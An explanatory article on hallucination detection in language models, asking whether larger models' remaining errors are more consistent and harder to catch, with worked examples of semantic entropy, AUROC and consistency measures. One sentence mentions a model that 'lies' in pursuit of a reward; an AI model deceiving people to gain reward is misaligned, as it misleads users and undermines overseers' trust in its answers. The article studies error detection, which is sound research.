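# Are larger language models' remaining errors more confident and harder to detect?

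## What are consistent errors, and how do detectors look for mistakes?

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, one small piece at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers are fluent whether or not they are true, so a false answer usually looks no different from a true one. Researchers often call false answers hallucinations, but the word has no settled meaning. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 competing frameworks for it and applies the word to errors of every sort. A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked the same question. Many automatic methods for catching mistakes look for variation between repeated answers, which consistent errors do not show.

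### How a model draws an answer

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a question and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the answer. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token, and the process repeats until the routine picks a token that marks the end. Because the picks are random, the same question can produce different answers. The picks depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the random number generator and is unrelated to the question.

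A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and the probability of picking that token at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same scores yield 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most likely candidate more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks that candidate and gives the same answer on every run. Researchers call this the greedy answer and commonly treat it as the model's best attempt.

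False answers can also arise without random picks. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a model cannot take back a token once it has produced it. They give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". The word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way, and GPT-4 completed this one by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system (it is the second largest). They also note that when a true statement has many possible wordings and a false one has only a few, a single false wording can be more probable than any one of the true wordings. Since neither mechanism needs randomness, these errors may well recur on every run.

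### Errors that change and errors that stay

Imagine two models that each receive the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. One of them answers Sydney four times, Melbourne three times, Canberra twice and Perth once. The other answers Sydney ten times. An examiner who asks only once and happens to get Sydney from both will record the same mistake twice. The difference appears only with repetition, and a simple way to express it is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer: 0.4 for one model and 1 for the other. (Many papers call this quantity self-consistency.)

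*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a real case from Med-HALT, a set of medical examination questions. The question describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors test her for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B and its further-trained version, Llama3-8B-Instruct, make the same error on it. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B changed its answer, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. The researchers varied the order of the options rather than the random seed, so this test differs slightly from repeated sampling, and one question proves nothing general about the two models. But it shows why the distinction matters in practice. A measure of uncertainty can flag shifting answers, which confuse users and wear down their trust. Ganesh and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty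 will not deal with consistent errors, which spread misinformation and require outside fact-checking or better training data.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did much to popularise the distinction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They use the term "confabulations" for hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes an incorrect one, under identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from cases that look similar but have other causes: a model that is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, a model that "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures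 of reasoning or generalisation.

Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy (explained below) to catch confabulations, and wrote that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", though later critics sometimes present consistent errors as something the method overlooked. In their discussion they repeat that it does not directly address models that are confidently wrong because of how they were trained, and they recommend treating such cases separately. They also concluded that confabulations are a principal category of error. Their tests counted every wrong answer as a target, including consistent errors that the method was never meant to find, and semantic entropy still beat detectors that can in principle spot other kinds of error. This inference is indirect, because a rival detector may do badly for reasons unrelated to the mix of errors, and it rests largely on models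 from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Much of the dispute is about whether it holds for larger and better models.

Vocabulary varies between papers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for a question that a model gets wrong under every rewording, which is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning in *Nature*. Ganesh and colleagues avoid the word and use "randomness" and "prompt-agnostic errors" instead.

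### Four families of detector

A detector takes a question and a model's answer and returns an error score, which should be high when the answer is wrong. It has no access to the correct answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sort the mainstream methods into four families, according to whether they use token probabilities, repeated samples, the model's evaluation of its own answer, or its internal activations.

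#### Likelihood scores

The method that requires the least computation uses probabilities the model has already computed. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Each additional token multiplies the product by at most one, so long answers score low merely because they are long. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which in this example corresponds to a probability of about 0.71 per token. Farquhar and colleagues also do this, although they concede that it has little theoretical justification.

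Orgad and colleagues also try using the lowest token value in the answer instead of the mean, and limiting the calculation to the tokens that carry the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) use the probability of the first token, or the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens.

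All of these assume that a model gives false answers a lower probability than true ones. Azaria and Mitchell regard the raw probability of a sentence as only a weak signal of truth, because it also depends on the sentence's length and on how common its words are. Tan and colleagues object that a consistent error, which appears in every sample, should intuitively have a high probability. That doesn't always follow, because a model can spread its probability over a dozen wordings of one false claim, each of them fairly improbable. The objection is stronger for short answers, which can be worded in fewer ways.

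#### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to compare repeated answers to the same question. SelfCheckGPT, an early example, draws several responses to one prompt and measures how much they differ. But answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, so comparing strings directly finds disagreement where there is none. To avoid this problem, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which has three steps.

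1. Draw a set of answers to the question from the model, typically about ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one implies the truth of the other in the context of the question. A separate language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy of the result, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different meanings.

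With *p(c)* for the probability of the group with meaning *c*, the formula is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with the same probabilities, the entropy over wordings is still 0.94. But the first two answers mean the same thing, so semantic entropy groups them with a combined probability of 0.9 and falls to 0.33.

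Many companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues also use a version that takes the probability of a group to be the share of samples that fall into it. For the imaginary model that answered Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth in shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives an entropy of 1.28. For the model that answered Sydney ten times, the entropy is zero, because its only group has a share of 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The entropy would also be zero if all ten answers were Canberra.

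The grouping step can go wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand and found it correct in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where some samples gave the year of a broadcaster's digital launch and others gave the exact date. The method put them in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

These detectors rely on errors varying from sample to sample while correct answers stay the same. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, for example, treats low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that such checks are principled for arbitrary errors but miss those that a model reliably repeats. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced ten identical outputs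 for roughly 12% of its hallucinations on a standard set of reading questions.

#### P(True)

Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and a proposed answer, with the options (A) True and (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". In a second version, they first show the model five answers it has sampled, labelled as brainstormed ideas, and then ask about one of them. The extra answers improved the model's judgement markedly on tasks with short answers and less on those with long ones.

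P(True) relies on a model being able to recognise as false an answer it has just produced, much as a person may find it easier to check a proof than to write one. Kadavath and colleagues found support for this, and performance mostly improved as their models grew. They also warn that models tend to find their own samples plausible, which makes self-assessment harder than judging answers from elsewhere. Consistent errors seem especially hard to catch this way, because the same network that produced the false answer has to reject it. If all five brainstormed ideas are the same, the model also has no other answer to compare it with.

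#### Probes

The last family examines the model's internal computation instead of its output. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether a statement or an answer is correct. Azaria and Mitchell trained one using 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They always tested it on a subject left out of its training, so that it could not succeed by learning, for example, which cities are in which countries. Half of the test sentences were true, and the probe's average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the underlying model.

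They reasoned that a model needs some internal representation of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next, since a falsehood is more likely than a truth to be followed by a correction. Every probe similarly assumes that a false answer leaves a trace in the activations even when the output shows none. A probe also needs access to the inside of the model and answers already marked right or wrong, and it assumes that the errors it will meet resemble those it was trained on. This last assumption often fails, and Orgad and colleagues found that probes carried over only between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts. It is also unclear what a successful probe has learned. Kadavath and colleagues, who trained a related predictor of whether a model knows the answer to a question, acknowledge that it might be learning how hard the question is in general. A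 probe that relied on difficulty would be of little use against a popular misconception, because the question looks easy and the model's answer is familiar.

### Scoring a detector

Most of these studies compare detectors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

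Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two correct answers the scores 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.2 and 0.3, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would give the same result, because only the order of the scores matters. AUROC therefore doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of error.

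When all the samples for a wrong answer have the same meaning, its semantic entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. The error can then tie with a correct answer but never look more suspicious than one. If every wrong answer in a test is like this, semantic entropy computed from those samples cannot reach an AUROC above 0.5. If the samples for some correct answers also vary in meaning, the AUROC falls below 0.5, which is worse than chance, because the detector rates those correct answers as more suspicious than the errors.

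### A formal definition and a hypothesis

Tan and colleagues turned the intuitive idea into a definition. For a given question, take the model's greedy answer *g* and draw *k* further samples at a temperature above zero. The answer is a self-consistent error if

$$r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_k \equiv g \quad \text{and } g \text{ is wrong,}$$

where the sign ≡ means "has the same meaning as". Any other wrong greedy answer is an inconsistent error. In their experiments they set *k* to 15 and the temperature to 0.5, tested sameness of meaning by mutual entailment as Kuhn and colleagues do, and had a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, mark the answers against a reference. They removed refusals to answer. In a manual review of 300 of the marks they disagreed with one.

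The definition is strict in that a single differing sample among the fifteen makes an error inconsistent, but lenient in that lowering the sampling temperature can make the same error count as consistent. A count of consistent errors therefore means little without the sampling settings. For example, if a model at temperature 1 gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2, the chance that all fifteen samples are wrong is about 3.5%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.94, and the chance of fifteen wrong samples rises to about 40%. *HACK* (2025), which classifies hallucinations by certainty and by knowledge, found the same tendency in Mistral models, which showed more high-certainty hallucinations at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

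Other researchers define consistency differently. Ganesh and colleagues call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen layouts of the question produce the same choice with a probability of at least 0.8. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* requires a wrong answer to every rewording, though not the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues keep the wording fixed, so an error that is consistent in their sense may disappear when someone rephrases the question. A consistent error also doesn't show that the model lacks the right answer. Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a slightly different setting, for example as a request from a child with a school project. Some of the answers were now false, and some of these had high certainty by every measure they tried, including semantic entropy.

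The hypothesis combines two claims that Tan and colleagues put forward. The first is that as language models grow and improve, consistent errors make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. The second claim is that the remaining errors are harder to detect, and not only for methods that rely on disagreement, since all four families of detection methods did worse on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. "More confident" here means high probability or high agreement, not an assured tone.

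One of these claims can be true while another is false. Consistent errors could make up a growing share of all mistakes without becoming more numerous, because inconsistent errors are disappearing. That larger share would weaken semantic entropy, which relies on disagreement between samples. But P(True) and probes don't rely on that disagreement, and they might improve with the model quickly enough to compensate.

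## Which measurements would show that the remaining errors are harder to detect?

Researchers can test whether errors are becoming harder to detect by counting consistent errors per 100 questions, calculating the share of all errors that are consistent, estimating how often a unanimous answer is wrong, or scoring a detector with AUROC. A larger model can look worse than a smaller one on one of these measures, better on another and no different on a third.

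### Two invented models

In this invented example, a small model and a large model each give several sampled answers to the same 100 questions. The samples for a question are unanimous if they all have the same meaning. The small model gets 40 questions wrong, and its samples are unanimous on 10% of its errors and 60% of its correct answers. The large model gets 10 questions wrong, and its samples are unanimous on 40% of its errors and 90% of its correct answers.

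| Per 100 questions (invented) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, samples unanimous | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, samples disagree | 36 | 6 |
| Right, samples unanimous | 36 | 81 |
| Right, samples disagree | 24 | 9 |

Both models make four consistent errors per 100 questions, but these are 10% of the first model's 40 errors and 40% of the second model's 10. The simplest detector flags an answer whenever the samples disagree, so it misses exactly the consistent errors, where every sample gives the same wrong answer. The share of errors it misses therefore also rises from 10% to 40%, but this follows directly from the rise in consistency. Only detectors that use something besides agreement can provide separate evidence that the errors are harder to detect.

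A user who has just received a unanimous answer needs a different number. They don't know whether the answer is an error, so they want the probability that it is wrong given that it is unanimous. Bayes' rule gives this risk. With *e* for the model's error rate, *w* for the share of its wrong answers that are unanimous and *r* for the share of its right answers that are unanimous,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{unanimous}) = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,r}$$

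The risk is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36), or 10%, for the small model and 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.81), or about 4.7%, for the large one. It has more than halved, although the share of errors that the detector misses has quadrupled, because the large model gives the same number of unanimous errors but far more unanimous correct answers. For its risk to stay at 10%, 90% of its errors would have to be unanimous.

The risk also depends on how many answers the user acts on. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) plots risk against coverage, the fraction of questions left after dropping the answers with the lowest agreement. A user who keeps only unanimous answers covers 40% of the questions with the small model and 85% with the large one. To cover 85% with the small model, the user would have to add 45 of the 60 answers on which its samples disagree. If the user chose those 45 at random, about 31 of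 the 85 answers would be wrong, a risk of 36%.

### Why AUROC can stay the same

AUROC compares random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The detector in the example has only two possible scores, flagged and not flagged, so many pairs tie. With the small model, it flags the wrong answer and not the right one in 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of pairs. In another 42% it flags both or neither, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. With the large model, the calculation starts from 0.6 × 0.9, which is again 54%, and the ties again come to 42%. The AUROC is 0.75 for both models. In general, for this detector,

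$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r - w}{2}$$

Unanimity has become more common by 30 percentage points among both right and wrong answers, and the two changes cancel out. (The treatment of ties matters here. The formula in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts only pairs in which the wrong answer scores strictly higher. Taken literally, it would give 0.54 for both models.)

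A detector can have the same AUROC on two models but be more useful on one of them. Here, the detector flags answers on which a model's samples disagree. It misses 10% of the small model's errors and raises a false alarm on 40% of its correct answers, while for the large model it misses 40% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of correct answers. A fair comparison of missed errors should hold the false-alarm rate fixed, which can be done by flagging some answers at random. If the detector also flags a random third of the large model's unanimous answers, its false-alarm rate rises to 40% and it misses 27% of the errors, compared with 10% for the small model. If it instead flags only a random quarter of the answers on which the small model's samples disagree, its false-alarm rate falls to 10% and it misses 78% of the errors, compared with 40% for the large model. The large model's errors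 are therefore harder to catch for a user who can tolerate many false alarms, but easier for one who can tolerate few. The most convincing evidence for the hypothesis would be that several types of detector miss more of a larger model's errors at every practical false-alarm rate.

#### The ceiling of 0.5

Tan and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by scoring detectors on two test sets, one with correct answers and consistent errors and the other with correct answers and inconsistent errors. On the first set, a detector that uses only agreement cannot have an AUROC above 0.5, because correct answers can at best tie with consistent errors. In the example, they tie only when the correct answer is also unanimous, so the AUROC is *r*/2, which is 0.30 for the small model and 0.45 for the large one.

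The ceiling is strict only when the same samples are used to classify the errors and to score the detector. Tan and colleagues classified errors with fifteen samples and computed semantic entropy from ten. If the ten were drawn separately, some of them may have differed even when the fifteen agreed. That could be why two of the eight AUROCs they report for semantic entropy on consistent errors are 0.52 and 0.54, slightly above 0.5.

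Scoring the two types separately can also show improvements that don't appear in the overall AUROC. In the example, the detector's AUROC on inconsistent errors is 0.80 with the small model and 0.95 with the large one. On consistent errors, it rises from 0.30 to 0.45. The overall AUROC is the average of the scores on the two types, weighted by how common each type is. It is 0.75 for both the small model (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30) and the large one (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45), because consistent errors, on which the detector scores lower, make up 10% of the small model's errors and 40% of the large model's.

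#### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice tests complicate comparisons between models of different accuracy. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in a model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out how much this limits a detector. Suppose a model has accuracy *a* on questions where a random guess succeeds with probability *c*, and it either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. The fraction of questions to which it knows the answer is then *K* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), and the highest AUROC that any detector using only the model's output can expect is

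$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Althoubi applies this to Gemma-3-12B, which scored 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. On these assumptions, the model knew about 18% of the answers, 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the AUROC ceiling was 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is far below a perfect score of 1 but closer to this ceiling. The assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options is crude, since models can often rule out an option or two. Still, a more accurate model guesses less and so has a higher ceiling. AUROC may therefore rise with model size even if consistent errors remain just as hard to detect.

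### Measuring repetition without a cut-off

So far, answers have been classified only as unanimous or not. Two recent measures use the whole set of samples instead, but they measure different things.

#### The collision index

Althoubi's collision index is the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from a model's samples on one question are the same. If *n* samples are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

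$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a\,(n_a - 1)}{n\,(n - 1)}$$

The imaginary model answered Sydney four times, Melbourne three times, Canberra twice and Perth once. Eight of its answers are wrong, and the index, which excludes the two correct ones, is (12 + 6 + 0)/56, or 0.32.

The index is undefined when fewer than two samples are wrong, so Althoubi averages it over the questions with at least two. Comparing models of different accuracy is therefore risky, because their averages cover different questions, and the better model's average covers mainly those it finds hardest. On the mathematics set MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had two or more wrong samples on 117 problems without its reasoning mode and on only 25 with it. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on the 21 problems that had at least two wrong samples in both modes, and did the same for the other test sets. The index was higher with reasoning in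 all nine of these matched comparisons. Althoubi also withdrew a simpler measure, the rate of problems on which every sample was wrong, because it depends on how much room a model has left to improve.

#### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical decomposition that splits a model's error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual samples around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total that comes from variance, summed over all questions *i*:

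$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time, and it approaches 1 as variance comes to account for all the error.

The main version in the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. Each sample *f* assigns a probability to every possible answer. If the model simply picks an answer, that answer has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. To get the average prediction, Hägele and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities across samples, convert them back and rescale them to add up to 1. With *y* for the correct answer and a bar for the average prediction,

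$$\text{bias}^2 = D_{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar f), \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\right]$$

The bias term is the penalty for using the average prediction in place of the truth, and the variance is the mean penalty for using a single sample in place of the average prediction. A probability of zero can make these penalties infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10<sup>−12</sup> to every probability and rescale.

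They also computed a version based on squared differences, the Brier form, and found similar patterns with both. The Brier form is easier to work out by hand. If *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of samples that give answer *c*, the variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The squared bias is the sum of the squared differences between each answer's share and its target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others.

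#### Three questions compared

The table applies these measures to three invented questions, each sampled ten times. The KL column assumes eleven possible answers.

| Ten samples | Agreement | Collision index | Error-incoherence (Brier) | Error-incoherence (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six right, four identical wrong | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | almost 1 |
| Ten identical wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

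The question with six right answers has the highest possible collision index, because its four wrong answers are all the same. But its samples still vary a great deal between right and wrong. In the Brier form, the squared bias is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 and the variance is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, so variance makes up 60% of the error. A detector based on disagreement would flag this question, and majority voting would get it right. A high collision index therefore shows that a model's wrong answers tend to be the same, not that they are undetectable. This sameness becomes dangerous once the wrong answer is also the most common one.

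The row with ten different wrong answers shows a weakness of error-incoherence. The answers are as scattered as they could be, yet variance makes up less than half of the error in the Brier form. A model that is never right has a large bias however much its answers vary, because their average is far from the truth. The KL form gives a higher figure, but when each sample is a single answer, that figure depends on the added constant. Raising the constant from 10<sup>−12</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> would lower the figure from 0.82 to 0.73. Low error-incoherence can therefore mean either that a model repeats one wrong answer or that it is hardly ever right.

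The measure adds up variance and error across questions before dividing, so questions with large errors also dominate it. For the three questions together, the Brier form gives 1.38/4.80, or 0.29. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how many errors there are. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error rate and higher error-incoherence at the same time. They found that the trend in error-incoherence with model size depends on how hard the questions are, but neither a rise nor a fall would show whether there were more consistent errors than before.

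### How sampling changes the count

Tan and colleagues count an error as consistent only if every sample matches, a rule that becomes stricter with each sample added. If a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.95 each time, the chance that all its samples match is 77% for five samples, 46% for fifteen and 8% for fifty. Most such errors would therefore count as consistent with five samples and as inconsistent with fifty, even though the model is the same.

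Ding uses a looser rule, which counts an answer as highly consistent if its agreement is at least 0.8. In that study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. An answer with probability 0.8 has about a 58% chance of meeting this rule, compared with a 3.5% chance of meeting a rule that requires fifteen matching samples. The looser rule is less sensitive to occasional differing samples, but it also includes answers that the model gives only four times in five, and a detector such as semantic entropy could still flag some of those.

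With more samples, correct answers are also less often unanimous, though their unanimity usually falls more slowly than that of wrong answers. Suppose each new sample repeats a correct answer with probability 0.99 and a wrong one with probability 0.95. A detector that flags any disagreement then has an AUROC of 0.70 with 15 samples and 0.76 with 50. Measured gains can be smaller. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tests a version of semantic entropy on tasks where a model writes commands for other software. Going from 10 to 30 samples raised the method's mean AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.03, and going to 40 did not improve it further.

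The number of samples can also affect which detector looks best. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Agreement between samples became a better detector as the number of samples grew, but at moderate numbers it did worse than the confidence that the models stated in words.

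A small sample can miss some of the answers a model could produce. Even if fifteen sampled answers all match, the chance that the next one will differ could be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) addresses this general problem by adapting methods that ecologists use to measure diversity when they have not observed every species. One of these, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the number of answers that have appeared exactly once to estimate how much is missing. When all the samples agree, there are no such answers, so the basic estimator gives an estimate of zero. It therefore doesn't help with errors repeated in every sample, which matter most here. Hägele and colleagues found that their averages over all questions settled at around 30 samples, but they warn that this need not hold for individual questions,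 where further samples may still turn up rare answers.

Temperature matters at least as much, because lowering it makes more errors count as consistent. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) notes that sampling-based detectors should not be expected to work when the temperature is very low. In the function-calling tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the AUROC of semantic entropy by up to 0.09. Raising it to 1.5 added up to 0.04, but higher temperatures undid the gain. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a mixture of temperatures produced more varied answers and a closer link between consistency and correctness than a fixed temperature of 0.25.

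Measured variance also depends on what changes between samples besides the random seed. In their multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of worked examples before the question, drawing three samples with each. Their variance therefore includes changes in the answer from one prompt to another, whereas Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed.

Finally, the answer format affects how often answers repeat by chance. Ding compares GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, with AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement cannot fall below a quarter on GPQA-Diamond, even if a model guesses at random, but it can fall close to zero on AIME. Two random wrong answers collide one time in three on GPQA-Diamond and about one time in a thousand on AIME. A collision index of 0.4 would therefore be barely above chance on GPQA-Diamond,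 but on AIME it would show that the model strongly favours particular wrong answers.

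## Do consistent errors persist as models grow?

Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models of different sizes. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This directly supports the claim that consistent errors make up a growing share of mistakes. But the number could stay level for several reasons. Larger models may keep making the same mistakes, or replace old mistakes with new ones. They may give the same answer more often when asked again, whether it is right or wrong. Or they may give correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong.

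### The size comparison

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Five of the nine models are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and have 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The other four are from Meta's Llama 3 family and have 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. Models within a family share much of their design, so they differ mainly, though rarely only, in size. The questions came from SciQ (science exam questions) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). The researchers used the same sampling settings for every model, fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5, so different settings can't explain why one model's errors look more consistent than another's.

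Tan and colleagues show the SciQ counts as bars in a chart, so the direction of the change is more certain than any exact share. Both model families follow the same pattern. If inconsistent errors fall and consistent errors don't, consistent errors must make up a larger share of all errors. As with the two invented models earlier, that share can rise even as accuracy improves a lot, and a slight rise in the number of consistent errors does little to offset that improvement.

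The number of consistent errors is also very sensitive to how concentrated a model's answers are. If a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.94 at the chosen temperature, all fifteen samples match about 40% of the time. At 0.98, they match about 74% of the time. So 100 questions at 0.94 would yield around 40 consistent errors, as would 54 questions at 0.98. A larger model could therefore correct almost half of the wrong answers a smaller model usually gives and still show the same number of consistent errors, because it repeats the remaining ones slightly more reliably.

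### The same mistakes or new ones

Even if the number of consistent errors stays the same as models grow, the errors themselves may change. For example, a small model might make 100 consistent errors. A larger one might answer 70 of those questions correctly but give fixed wrong answers to 70 others on which the small model's answers varied. Both models would make 100 consistent errors, but only 30 would be on the same questions. If models of every size consistently get the same questions wrong, the cause is probably in the questions or in training data the models share. If the errors change with size, growth is correcting old misconceptions while turning some varying guesses into fixed wrong answers.

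The available comparisons suggest that consistent errors vary a lot between models. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors recur in Llama-3.1-70B, a model five times as large. *HACK* found similarly little overlap among Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of models, the researchers took questions that both could answer and rephrased the request until some answers turned false. The two models shared only 9% to 16% of all the errors that either one made.

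Both comparisons are between models from different families, so they show that a model's consistent errors are mostly specific to that model rather than an unavoidable result of hard questions. They don't show how many of Qwen2.5-3B's errors reappear in Qwen2.5-72B. That overlap could be much higher, because models in the same family usually learn from similar text. Until someone compares model sizes question by question, we can safely say that consistent errors persist in number, but not that the same individual errors persist.

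### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues studied a narrower kind of mistake, false answers given with high certainty to questions the model can answer correctly. To test for knowledge, they showed a model three worked examples and collected six answers to each question, one greedy and five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six matched the reference exactly. They then asked the question again after one of two introductions. One is the child's request for help with a school project, mentioned earlier. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. They classed a false greedy answer after either introduction as an error despite knowledge.

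To decide which of these errors were certain, the researchers used their two first-token scores and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated false answers from correct ones, by minimising the number of false answers on the certain side plus the number of correct answers on the uncertain side. Even at the best cut-off, between 10% and 40% of the false answers were on the certain side. With Mistral-7B and the child's introduction, for example, the cut-off was a first-token probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the false answers exceeded it. Simhi and colleagues fitted the cut-off to equal numbers of false and correct answers, although false ones are much rarer in this setting. This made the test stricter, because when they tried the natural mix, the cut-off was lower and more errors counted as certain.

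*HACK*, by an expanded version of the same team, repeated the experiment with more natural requests, such as an instruction to answer accurately and not to speculate. Models were certain in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the measure and the question set. The question set made a large difference for Mistral-7B, where the share of certain errors, measured by first-token probability, was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The errors are often mundane. For example, when told to be fully correct and factual, Gemma-2-9B changed its answer for a solid with five flat faces from "pentahedron" to "pentagon".

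The percentages above are shares of a small group of errors. When the request was natural, Mistral-7B gave false answers to about 5% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and about 9% of the Natural Questions it knew. Multiplying these rates by those shares gives high-certainty errors on roughly 1% and 4% of known questions, though the products are approximate because the two sets of figures average over slightly different requests. High-certainty errors of this type are therefore uncommon, but a user who relies on certainty to catch mistakes will miss a sizeable fraction of the mistakes.

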